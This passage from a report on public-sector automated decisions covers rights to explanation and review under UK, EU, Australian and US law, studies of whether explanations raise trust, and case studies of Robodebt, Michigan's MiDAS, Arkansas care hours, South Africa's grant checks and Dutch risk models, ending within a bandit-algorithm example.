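In the United Kingdom, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has applied since 5 February 2026. It covers significant decisions based on personal data and made solely by automated processing. The person affected has a right to information about the decision, and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

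These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even when the machine's advice strongly influenced the outcome. Huq (2026) examines this gap in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. Mrs Lind has all four safeguards if the office's computer refuses her a visit, but none under Article 22C if the computer recommends a refusal and a nurse considers her file before agreeing. A nurse merely clicking "approve" should not count as meaningful involvement, but Mrs Lind can't see how long the nurse spent on her file.

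Huq looks for a remedy in the duty to inquire, an older duty of English public law that comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. The education minister doubted that it could do so in time, since teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and he ordered it to carry out an earlier plan for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers, so he had not informed himself adequately.

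Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation must likewise examine both the system and the case. Before signing Monday's list, the nurse's managers should know whether anyone has tested the score on people like those in their district. How much they must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the score.

Courts apply this duty leniently, stepping in only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig has questioned whether that standard is strict enough for AI. Huq replies that it can stay as it is, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it becomes not to know whether the system works. That seems right, but the duty concerns only what the authority knew. If the office had thorough test results, it would have met the duty even if nobody could tell Mrs Lind why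 she was refused.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the wider body of law on AI "patchy and confused". The committee warns that gaps between regulators will leave some people without redress.

### Australia's planned framework

Australia is still working towards a general law on automated decisions by federal agencies, so agencies do not yet have duties under one. In 2023 a royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful debt-recovery scheme, recommended a consistent legal framework under which agencies would say in plain language when and how they automate decisions, offer a clear route to review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on the idea between November 2024 and January 2025. The government took it further in 2026, and the Attorney-General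 will lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

Any right to review will also need people to carry out the reviews. Boughey (2026) observes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

### A secret score in Houston

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision, so people have relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered scores meant to measure how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. A private company calculated the scores with secret software, and the school district used them as grounds for ending teachers' employment. The district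 did not check the scores itself, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own. Correcting one teacher's score would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, and that analysis might have changed every other teacher's score.

The court held that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and so risked losing their jobs by mistake. It allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. But it rejected their separate claim that the scores were too poor a measure to use at all, because the Constitution requires only a rational link between a method and a legitimate aim. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

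The ruling does not bind other courts, and it depended on the teachers having a legally protected interest in their jobs. Someone in Mrs Lind's position in the United States could not rely on it if she had no legal entitlement to a visit.

The Houston teachers needed enough detail to recalculate a score, whereas the Luxembourg judges wanted CK to be able to understand hers. A formula and a complete set of data might have satisfied the teachers' expert, but would not have been enough for CK. The two courts also treated secrecy differently. In the EU, a judge may see the secret and decide how much to disclose. The Texas court thought that the company could keep its secret, but that the proper remedy would then be to stop the district from using the scores for such decisions.

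### A record, a reason or a reviewer

| Law | Record | Reason | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Access to one's own data | The procedure and principles actually applied | On request, or other safeguards set by law |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 13, 14 and 86 | Automatic logs | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | An overseer who can override the system |
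| UK GDPR, Article 22C | No specific log | Information about the decision | On request |
| English duty to inquire | Enough information to decide rationally | None owed to the person under this duty | The official who signs |
| Due process in the Houston case | Enough detail to check the score | The cause of dismissal | A hearing |

A human reviewer can strengthen or weaken a person's position, depending on what else the law provides. Under Article 22C, Mrs Lind can ask for a human reviewer after an automated refusal, but she loses that right if a reviewer takes part before the decision. The AI Act requires human oversight, and its Article 86 entitles her to an explanation even when an official makes the decision.

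None of these laws requires a public body to use a controller that people can read. In practice, though, complying takes more work for an office that uses a learned score, especially if the score keeps changing. To tell Mrs Lind how a different discharge date would have affected her result, the office must still have the version that decided her case. If it refits the score every Sunday and people have a year to complain, it has to keep 52 versions usable.

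## Do people trust a decision more when they can trace it?

In surveys and experiments, people say that they want explanations, and they usually trust a decision somewhat more when they get one. An office that keeps 52 old versions of its score might hope for a similar gain in trust. But many people would give up the explanation for better results, and an explanation can also make people trust a decision that is wrong. These findings only partly support a stronger assumption that researchers who build controllers sometimes make. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a learned policy for sharing out health resources in Thailand, argues that in government "stakeholders demand" transparency and may accept worse performance to get it.

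### What people say they want

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 participants. In the first, 170 Americans each read about 20 uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that the AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 overall, 5 for parole reviews and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between an AI that decided alone and one that only advised a person. Mrs Lind's rights under Article 22C of the UK GDPR depend on that distinction.

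The next two studies used representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons, who rated the importance of explanations at 3.70 and 3.68 on average. Both groups' ratings were about 1.5 points higher when the stakes were high than when they were low, and almost 0.6 points higher when the AI was handing out something scarce. Since high stakes and scarcity tend to occur together, a fourth study separated them. It gave 84 people four versions of each of five cases, such as allocating vaccines when the flu is mild or deadly and the supply ample or short. High stakes added 0.85 points and scarcity added 0.49. In a fifth study, 261 people rated the importance of explanations for systems that were between 60 and 90 per cent accurate. Their ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average never dropped below 3.72.

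In Nussberger and colleagues' earlier studies, participants did not have to give up anything for an explanation. In Study 3B, 112 Americans used a slider with a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI at one end and the reverse at the other. Zero meant indifference, and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.41 to −0.30). High stakes and scarcity, the conditions in which people had valued explanations most, moved answers a further 0.42 and 0.30 towards accuracy. Study 3C repeated this with a representative sample of 1,344 Americans, each of whom saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. The average was −0.32 (−0.36 to −0.29), and the two shifts shrank to 0.28 and 0.15.

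Nussberger and colleagues describe the effects of stakes and scarcity in Study 3C as extremely small. The overall preference for accuracy was not large either. The published test statistics imply that answers had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference, and many answers probably favored explainability. The slider also offered an AI that was "not at all accurate", which is of no use however well people understand it, whereas a public body usually has to decide whether a readable rule is worth losing a few points of accuracy.

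A German study, *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, tested smaller differences with more than 3,000 people. Each participant made ten choices between two algorithms, or no algorithm, for predicting burglaries or skin cancer. The algorithms varied in cost, transparency, whether stakeholders had a say in the design, and how many real cases they detected. Detection mattered most to participants. For burglaries, they valued some transparency about as much as detecting four or five more cases in every hundred, and the study concludes that people will trade transparency for "small effectiveness gains".

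Calling this effect "small" is debatable. Most participants who judged burglary algorithms chose among ones that detected 5, 10 or 15 cases in a hundred, so four or five cases is nearly half the range. Where the algorithms detected between 85 and 95 per cent, transparency was worth more than six percentage points of detection. At that rate, a participant would be about equally happy with an opaque test that misses five cancers in a hundred and a transparent one that misses eleven.

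### What two juries decided

People answer surveys quickly and may never have thought about the subject. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two citizens' juries that had five days to think. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, whom the organisers selected to resemble the population of England. They questioned expert witnesses, discussed four cases in small groups and then voted by secret ballot for one of three systems.

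System A was an expert system that could explain its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), was as accurate as the expert, and people could find out which factors it used but not how it used them. System C, a deep-learning model, was more accurate than the expert and gave no explanation.

| Case | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation |
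|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donor kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two health cases, jurors said accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. They had heard that stroke patients seldom ask how a doctor reached the diagnosis. In recruitment they saw less need for accuracy, because they doubted there was one best person for a job, and they thought rejected applicants could use an explanation to do better next time. The criminal justice case, which was about whether someone was likely to reoffend, divided the jurors most. Many thought the data were subjective or biased, and that people could spot and challenge a bias more easily if the system was explainable. Others hoped an AI would remove the biases of individual officers.

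Stakes alone can't explain these votes, since criminal justice decisions can change a life as much as a transplant can. The jurors' reasons suggest they also considered whether the case had a right answer, whether the data could be trusted, and whether the person affected could use an explanation. A home visit is a health service, but a jury might worry more about the office's records of missed calls and late discharges than about a brain scan.

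One juror compared the kidney match to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". That may be enough for the patient who gets the kidney, but patients who are passed over have more reason to ask why, and Mrs Lind is in their position. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of witnesses may also have influenced the votes. The health witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses in the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff. Jurors never heard from an applicant whom a system had rejected.

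van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should set different rules for different fields and not give everyone the same right to an explanation. The votes support that as a description of what the jurors wanted. They don't show how the jurors would have felt after a refusal.

### Does an explanation raise trust?

Some experiments give an explanation to one group of participants but not another, then compare how much each group trusts the decision. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) used two invented government decisions, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. He distinguished explainability from accessibility, which means that outsiders can access the algorithm. Explanations raised trust more than access did, and to some extent also raised trust in the official who made the decision, but the effects were not consistent across the two cases.

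Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), who were based at universities in China, repeated the experiment in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the result as mixed. Explanations again raised trust, but access to the algorithm also mattered, though it had no clear effect in the original experiment.

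Whether people get an explanation may matter more than what it contains. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise the public. In an experiment with 717 people, some participants learned the procedure behind the recommendation, some the reasons for it, and some both. Every version increased trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested instructions on how to get the result they wanted. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself. The photocopier study also suggests that content may matter less, since people let a stranger go ahead of them in the queue when the stranger gave an empty reason.

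The gains in trust are often modest. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, surveyed representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six systems, in fields including health, employment and public services. A plain-language explanation made people slightly more willing to delegate decisions to a system, mainly by improving their attitude towards it and less by changing what they believed about it. *From Explaining to Engaging* tested whether letting people interact with an explanation helps. In a child welfare case put to 562 people, some could reorder the factors behind a decision and others could ask questions about it. Neither group found the system significantly fairer than people who read a fixed text, and participants' existing attitudes to AI mattered more.

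Officials differ from the public, and from one another, in how they respond to transparency. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) compared 842 senior Finnish administrators with 3,245 citizens in another child protection case. Transparency made automated decisions seem more legitimate to both groups, but the effect was larger among the administrators.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found no such effect among 124 Dutch police officers. The officers had to choose where to cut off a fleeing suspect, and a mock AI recommended one of two places. After a cash machine robbery, for example, most officers would expect the robbers to head for the motorway. Officers trusted the AI more when it agreed with their own judgement, by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. An explanation added only 0.13 points, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.40. The study was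 too small to rule out a modest benefit, but explanations didn't persuade officers to accept advice they thought was wrong.

### Trust and warranted trust

A public body that wants good decisions should care whether people trust the right ones. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measures this by having participants decide alone, then showing them an AI's suggestion and letting them switch. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one counts as warranted trust, switching to a wrong suggestion as overtrust, and keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right as undertrust. Among participants who had used AI before, written explanations worked best, but those participants still accepted only 51.1 per cent of the suggestions that would have corrected a mistake, and 36.9 per cent of the wrong ones.

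In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested what happens when a person has important information that the AI lacks. They had 752 people act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave most weight to personality determined who was worth hiring. The AI never had the personality score. Participants didn't see it for the first 20 candidates either. They did see it for the next 20, and the researchers told them that the AI still lacked it. For every candidate, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. They earned money for each correct answer.

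In the second half, participants who saw only the recommendation agreed with it 77.3 per cent of the time. Agreement was 81.3 per cent among those who also saw a short version of the AI's reasoning and 81.7 per cent among those who saw a long version. The reasoning contained nothing about personality, which only the participants knew about, so it gave them no reason to trust the AI over their own knowledge. A nurse who remembers that Mrs Lind sounded confused on the phone is in the same position when she reads a fluent argument for refusing the visit.

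The loss in accuracy is harder to measure. Knowing the personality score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when no reasoning was displayed, 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. But the displayed reasoning had also made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was the better strategy, so part of the smaller improvement comes from a higher starting point.

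Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, define false trust as a proportion:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that people judged correct}}{\text{all answers that people judged correct}}$$

In one study, school leavers saw a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem, much like someone reading a refusal letter. False trust was highest, at 47.3 per cent, when the answer came with no explanation. It was 43.9 per cent with an argument in the answer's favour and 40.9 per cent with arguments for and against.

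That fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that ordinary explanations persuade people without informing them. Compared with no explanation, a one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers (from 61 to 75 per cent) more than acceptance of wrong ones (from about 53 to 58 per cent). Arguments on both sides raised acceptance of right answers to 68 per cent and cut acceptance of wrong ones to about 47 per cent. With only 25 people in each group, the differences for wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The two-sided format is still promising for an office to test, because a nurse who reads the case against a refusal has something to check.

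### Whose demand is it?

Most of these experiments sampled the general public or people who take part in online studies. The Finnish administrators and Dutch police officers were exceptions, and none of the samples consisted of judges, tribunal members or auditors. The public wants explanations, but "demand" is too strong a word because many people will give them up for accuracy, especially in medicine.

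People who use a system may prefer not to see its reasoning. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real loans of $10,000 with the help of an AI's predictions. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it, although its advice was the most profitable. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. They were less likely to avoid purely financial explanations, which suggests they preferred not to know about the discrimination. If officials have similar motives, their lack of interest in a trace is a reason for someone else to require one.

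A survey of the public can help a council decide how much accuracy to give up for a readable rule, since the council makes that choice on the public's behalf. It can't determine what evidence a tribunal or an auditor needs, because that depends on the job they have to do. Even if nine in ten people were content with unexplained refusals, a tribunal would still have to find out whether the office had the right discharge date for Mrs Lind.

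Courts also protect people whose interests the majority may not put first. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) asked about 9,000 people to choose between decision-makers for bank loans and pretrial release. Respondents gave the least weight to whether white people and minorities were wrongly refused at the same rate. A judge hearing a discrimination claim can't dismiss the issue because the public gives it the least weight.

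The German study poses a similar problem for auditors. Its participants valued transparency about equally whether the agency understood its own algorithm or independent experts had tested it thoroughly. These are very different to an auditor, because an audit exists so that nobody has to take the agency's word.

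## How do traceable rules go wrong?

An audit protects people only if somebody carries it out and has the power to act on the findings. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands to repay benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019 even though it relied on a division that anyone could check with a calculator. Systems in Michigan, Arkansas and South Africa also followed written logic and went badly wrong. For each system, we can ask whether the logic was written down, whether outsiders could see it, whether anyone with power examined it, and whether tracing it shortened the harm.

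### A false debt, worked out

Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. But according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the automated Robodebt system took a person's employment income for the whole year from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and sent a bill to anyone who failed to do so.

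Suppose Ben earned $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then lost his job. From January to June he received a benefit of $500 a fortnight and truthfully reported that he was earning nothing. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. The reduction for an income of $y$ dollars is then

$$r(y) = 0.5 \times \max(0,\; y - 100).$$

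Ben's tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which is $1,000 a fortnight when spread over 26 fortnights. An income of $1,000 reduces the benefit by $450, so the computer concludes that Ben should have received $50 a fortnight and not $500. He was on the benefit for 13 fortnights, which gives a debt of

$$13 \times r(1{,}000) = 13 \times 450 = 5{,}850 \text{ dollars}.$$

With the scheme's 10 per cent penalty, the bill comes to $6,435, although Ben owes nothing. He earned either $2,000 or nothing in each of the 26 fortnights, so the average of $1,000 is correct for the year but wrong for every fortnight.

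The royal commission's report on the scheme, quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, found that the department often spread income over the period of employment the employer had given, rather than over the whole year. Ben would not get a false debt if his employer gave the right dates. Someone who worked every other fortnight all year would still get one, however accurate the dates were.

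### Why so simple a formula survived

The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. According to the excerpts reproduced by Self Employed Australia, a pilot had already shown that about 60 per cent of the planned interventions would probably produce inaccurate debts because they relied on averaging. Senior officials went ahead anyway. They measured success by reviews completed and money saved, and nobody in charge asked whether the debts were real.

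The ministers who approved the scheme did not see the formula. The Department of Social Services had advised that using averages in this way was unlawful, but the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the advice, and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed".

By the end of 2016 the averaging was public and critics were attacking it. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who warned of the flaw in 2017 and remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that". A whistleblower in the benefits agency told a journalist that the system was producing wrong debts and that staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence people had already sent in. The minister replied within 15 minutes but did not address the wrong debts.

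The Commonwealth Ombudsman then investigated. This was the best chance to end the scheme early, but the two departments involved withheld documents and gave him a false account of how they had handled the legal advice. In April 2017 he reported that the system was operating lawfully. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared four other people. It did not refer the two for prosecution, because criminal courts could not have used key parts of the evidence.

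Tribunals did better. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that they rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme continued. Each successful challenge cancelled only that person's debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-instance decisions and making sure senior officials learn of them.

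Recipients could not easily expose the error. Ben could redo the division in a minute, but to overturn the debt he had to prove what he had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, and nobody had told him at the time to keep his payslips. The department defended averages as the best evidence available when people supplied nothing better. The dispute was therefore about what the average proved, which a correct trace of the calculation could not settle.

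The government abandoned the averaging after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it were unlawful. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

### Rules that the people affected could not see

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS, which compared the earnings claimants reported with those their employers reported. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS decided fraud cases without a person checking them, and some of the claims dated back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

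Northern Express describes Martin, a claimant with a part-time job. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each pay cheque and reported the result as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had earned each week. If she earned $100 one week and $300 the next, she would have reported $200 for both. The totals would match, but the weekly figures would not. MiDAS treated this mismatch as fraud. Martin spent a year and a half clearing her name, and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

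MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency re-examined 22,427 of these cases and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent, the error rate that made MiDAS notorious. The State of Michigan later completed a review of 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed, including 40,195 that the computer had decided. It reversed about 85 per cent of the computer's decisions, a rate that was still far too high.

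Another group of about 28,000 cases had involved staff to some extent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had re-examined 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5 per cent. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so this doesn't prove that they halved the error rate, but their involvement clearly did not guarantee a sound decision. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wage data, though it had accused Martin of fraud for averaging two weeks. Robodebt made the same error over a longer period.

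Many people could not contest the accusation in time. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor's finding that the agency had failed to give accused people adequate notice in 2014. When people did appeal, only 8 per cent of the fraud findings were upheld. The auditor published these findings in 2016, after the agency had stopped deciding fraud cases automatically. Tracing the old decisions led to corrections and refunds but came too late to prevent the accusations.

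Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help disabled and elderly people received at home each week. The state then began feeding the nurses' assessments into an algorithm, which sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire. Each group had a fixed number of hours. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for the people affected, told the radio station KHOZ that about half of them lost some of their care.

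In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Lecher (2018) reports on Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. Her care allowance fell from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could not tell her why. De Liban's organisation, Legal Aid of Arkansas, went to court, and the proceedings forced the state to explain how the system worked. This revealed that a software supplier had installed a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes. A separate coding error gave hundreds of people with cerebral palsy the wrong hours, mostly too few. Some of the questions were also faulty. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because he had no foot, and this reduced his apparent need for help.

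Anyone who compared the installed rule with the intended one, or tested it on a few invented patients, could easily have found these faults. But the people with a reason to check could not see the rule until they sued.

In May 2018 a state judge ordered the department to stop using the algorithm because it had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it. The Associated Press (2018) puts the number of recipients at about 8,000. The order concerned how the rule was adopted, so the state could lawfully bring the same algorithm back after proper notice. But the state could not simply return to the nurses. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes a federal official who told the state that it could not let nurses allocate hours at their own discretion. One reason to prefer a fixed method was that two nurses might give the same person different hours.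 The next method also caused trouble, and in 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle another case about reduced and terminated care, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

### A rule that anyone could read

South Africa published the full rule for its Social Relief of Distress grant, which was introduced in May 2020 and pays adults who cannot support themselves R370 a month, or about US$23. Under regulations in force since 2022, applicants apply online and a computer checks their applications against government databases and information from their banks. If more than R624 has entered an applicant's account in a month, the computer refuses the grant for that month.

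The bank check doesn't take into account what a deposit is for. Suppose Thandi has no income, and her sister sends her R700 to buy school shoes for the sister's son. The deposit is above R624, so Thandi loses her grant. She could not upload an explanation with her application, and the regulations barred new evidence on appeal, so an appeal would repeat the mistake.

The databases were also out of date. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (North Gauteng High Court, 2025), the applicants cited research from 2021 that found the unemployment records were one to two years behind. The researchers estimated that, as a result, 35 per cent of eligible people were wrongly rejected, about 4.5 million out of 13 million. The estimate predates the 2022 regulations, so it is a poor measure of the later system, but both sides in the case accepted that the databases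 were unreliable.

The government replied that it had to protect public money from fraud on a huge scale, that no other method proved a person's income as reliably as the bank check, and that a broader appeal process could correct mistakes. On 23 January 2025 Judge Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary, but held that these excluded people who were entitled to the grant. He found that the government was using them to save money. He declared the database checks, the bank checks and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. He also ruled that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, so Thandi's R700 would not count.

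The ruling shows how a readable rule can help people challenge it. The applicants could point to the regulation's wording and describe a case in which it gave an absurd result. They did not need source code, a machine-learning expert or the files of four million people.

But the government appealed, which under South African law normally suspends the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the applicants' claims that the databases wrongly exclude people 33 per cent of the time and that 99 per cent of appeals fail. The second figure is unsurprising if an appeal can only repeat the same check. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that three months after the hearing, the judges had still not ruled and the government was holding back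 its plan for a permanent basic income until they did.

### Two Dutch systems that learned

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefit to check. The model had learned its criteria from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, so nobody had written them down. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the highest-scoring applications went to an official, who was not told why the score was high. The official therefore could not question the reasons for the score.

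The Dutch Data Protection Authority examined the tax authority's model and found that one of the inputs had been whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. In July 2020 it ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. An outsider could establish this from a list of inputs, without understanding the whole model. But by then the tax authority had wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

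The model was only part of the cause. It helped choose whom to investigate, while a strict reading of the law determined how much parents had to repay. Parents who had failed to pay a small part of their share of childcare costs could lose the benefit for the whole year. A family that had received €10,000 and left €200 of its share unpaid might owe all €10,000. Anyone could read that rule, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

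Amsterdam tried to avoid a repeat when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025, with access to the model and its data. Smart Check used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and its designers could see how each one affected the score. The designers left out nationality, age and gender.

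The city's tests nevertheless showed that the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The designers changed the weight given to different cases in the training data, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Amsterdam dropped the model that November.

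The city found the biases by comparing errors across groups, a test it could also have run on a model nobody could read. Reading the model would not have revealed either bias, because none of the 15 factors was nationality and each looked reasonable by itself.

### What readability did and did not secure

| System | Was the logic written down? | Could outsiders see it? | Did anyone with power look? | Did tracing shorten the harm? |
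|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes | Critics worked out the averaging by late 2016 | Yes, but officials misled the Ombudsman | Only after four years |
| MiDAS | Yes | Often not even the accused | Auditor and courts | It mainly brought redress |
| Arkansas | Yes | Only through litigation | A state court | Yes, after more than two years |
| South African grant | Yes, in regulations | Yes | The High Court and then the appeal court | Not yet |
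| Dutch childcare model | No, the model learned it | No | The data protection authority | Too late for most families |
| Smart Check | Learned, but readable | Yes | The city, before full use | Testing did, within months |

Six cases can't show whether written rules fail more often than learned ones, especially because journalists and courts pay more attention to failures. They do show that errors in readable rules are easier to prove and, sometimes, to correct for everyone. Once the Australian government accepted that an average could not prove a debt, it could cancel every debt that relied on one. Dutch officials given an unexplained score had no comparable sentence or formula to challenge.

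How each public body organised its work, not how readable its rule was, determined whether outsiders could see the rule, whether its input data were corrected, and whether anyone had to act. Robodebt's managers in Australia received at least as clear a warning from their pilot as Amsterdam did from its own. But they were counting completed reviews and savings, whereas Amsterdam was running its pilot to find out whether to continue.

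## What does a controller gain by learning as it goes?

Amsterdam's pilot measured how well Smart Check worked in 2023. Even a controller that passes such a test is subject to drift, because the people it deals with change. A controller that learns from its own results can keep up with them, but it has to test, audit or visit some people partly to gather information.

### How fast a fixed rule ages

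Many poorer countries lack reliable income records, so they use a proxy means test to decide who gets aid. This formula predicts how poor a household is from facts an interviewer can check, such as the number of rooms and whether there is indoor plumbing. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, used surveys from four African countries over ten years to measure how the accuracy of such formulas changes over time. With up-to-date data, the error rate averaged 42.4 per cent, counting both poor households the formula left out and better-off ones it let in. Each year without an update added 1.7 percentage points. Programmes typically update only every five to eight years, by which time the error rate would be between 51 and 56 per cent.

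Both the data and the formula can go out of date. The data are old if the register still lists a motorbike that a family has sold, and the formula is old if motorbikes have become so cheap that poor families own them too. Aiken and colleagues found that old data did about three times as much damage as an old formula, so a formula that refits itself to new surveys but still uses old files would avoid only about a quarter of the damage. The visiting office is better placed because its points rule uses new discharge dates every Monday. Weighing the cost of surveys against the cost of misdirected aid, Aiken and colleagues recommend that most programmes update both the data and the formula every one to three years.

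Human judgements also become less accurate over time, though perhaps more slowly. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes a study in Burkina Faso in which a formula was at first better than village communities at identifying the poor. After one year, the communities' original rankings were more accurate than the formula, partly because villagers had given weight to factors that predicted later poverty.

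As a controller becomes outdated, it needs new information, and a bandit algorithm chooses its actions partly to get it. A more complex model doesn't make up for outdated information. Researchers writing on the World Bank's data blog examined how models predict poverty after a sudden shock makes people poorer. Housing, schooling and household size barely change in the months after a shock, so both simple and sophisticated models that relied on them predicted no change in poverty.

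### A bandit algorithm, worked out

In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe the algorithm they built to choose which travellers Greece tested for COVID-19 in 2020. The following example simplifies the algorithm and uses invented numbers. An airport has 100 tests a day, and its travellers come from country A or country B. Only results from the last 14 days count, because infection rates change quickly.

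The algorithm first estimates each country's infection rate. If $n$ travellers from a country took a test and $x$ were positive, the estimate is

$$\hat r = \frac{S_0 r_0 + x}{S_0 + n},$$

where $r_0$ is the typical rate across all countries and $S_0$ is the number of tests that this starting guess counts for. Suppose $r_0$ is 2 per cent and $S_0$ is 100. One positive among five tests would be a raw rate of 20 per cent, but the formula gives 3/105, or 2.9 per cent, because five tests prove little. As $n$ grows, the real results outweigh the guess.

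The second step measures how uncertain the estimate is. Its standard deviation is

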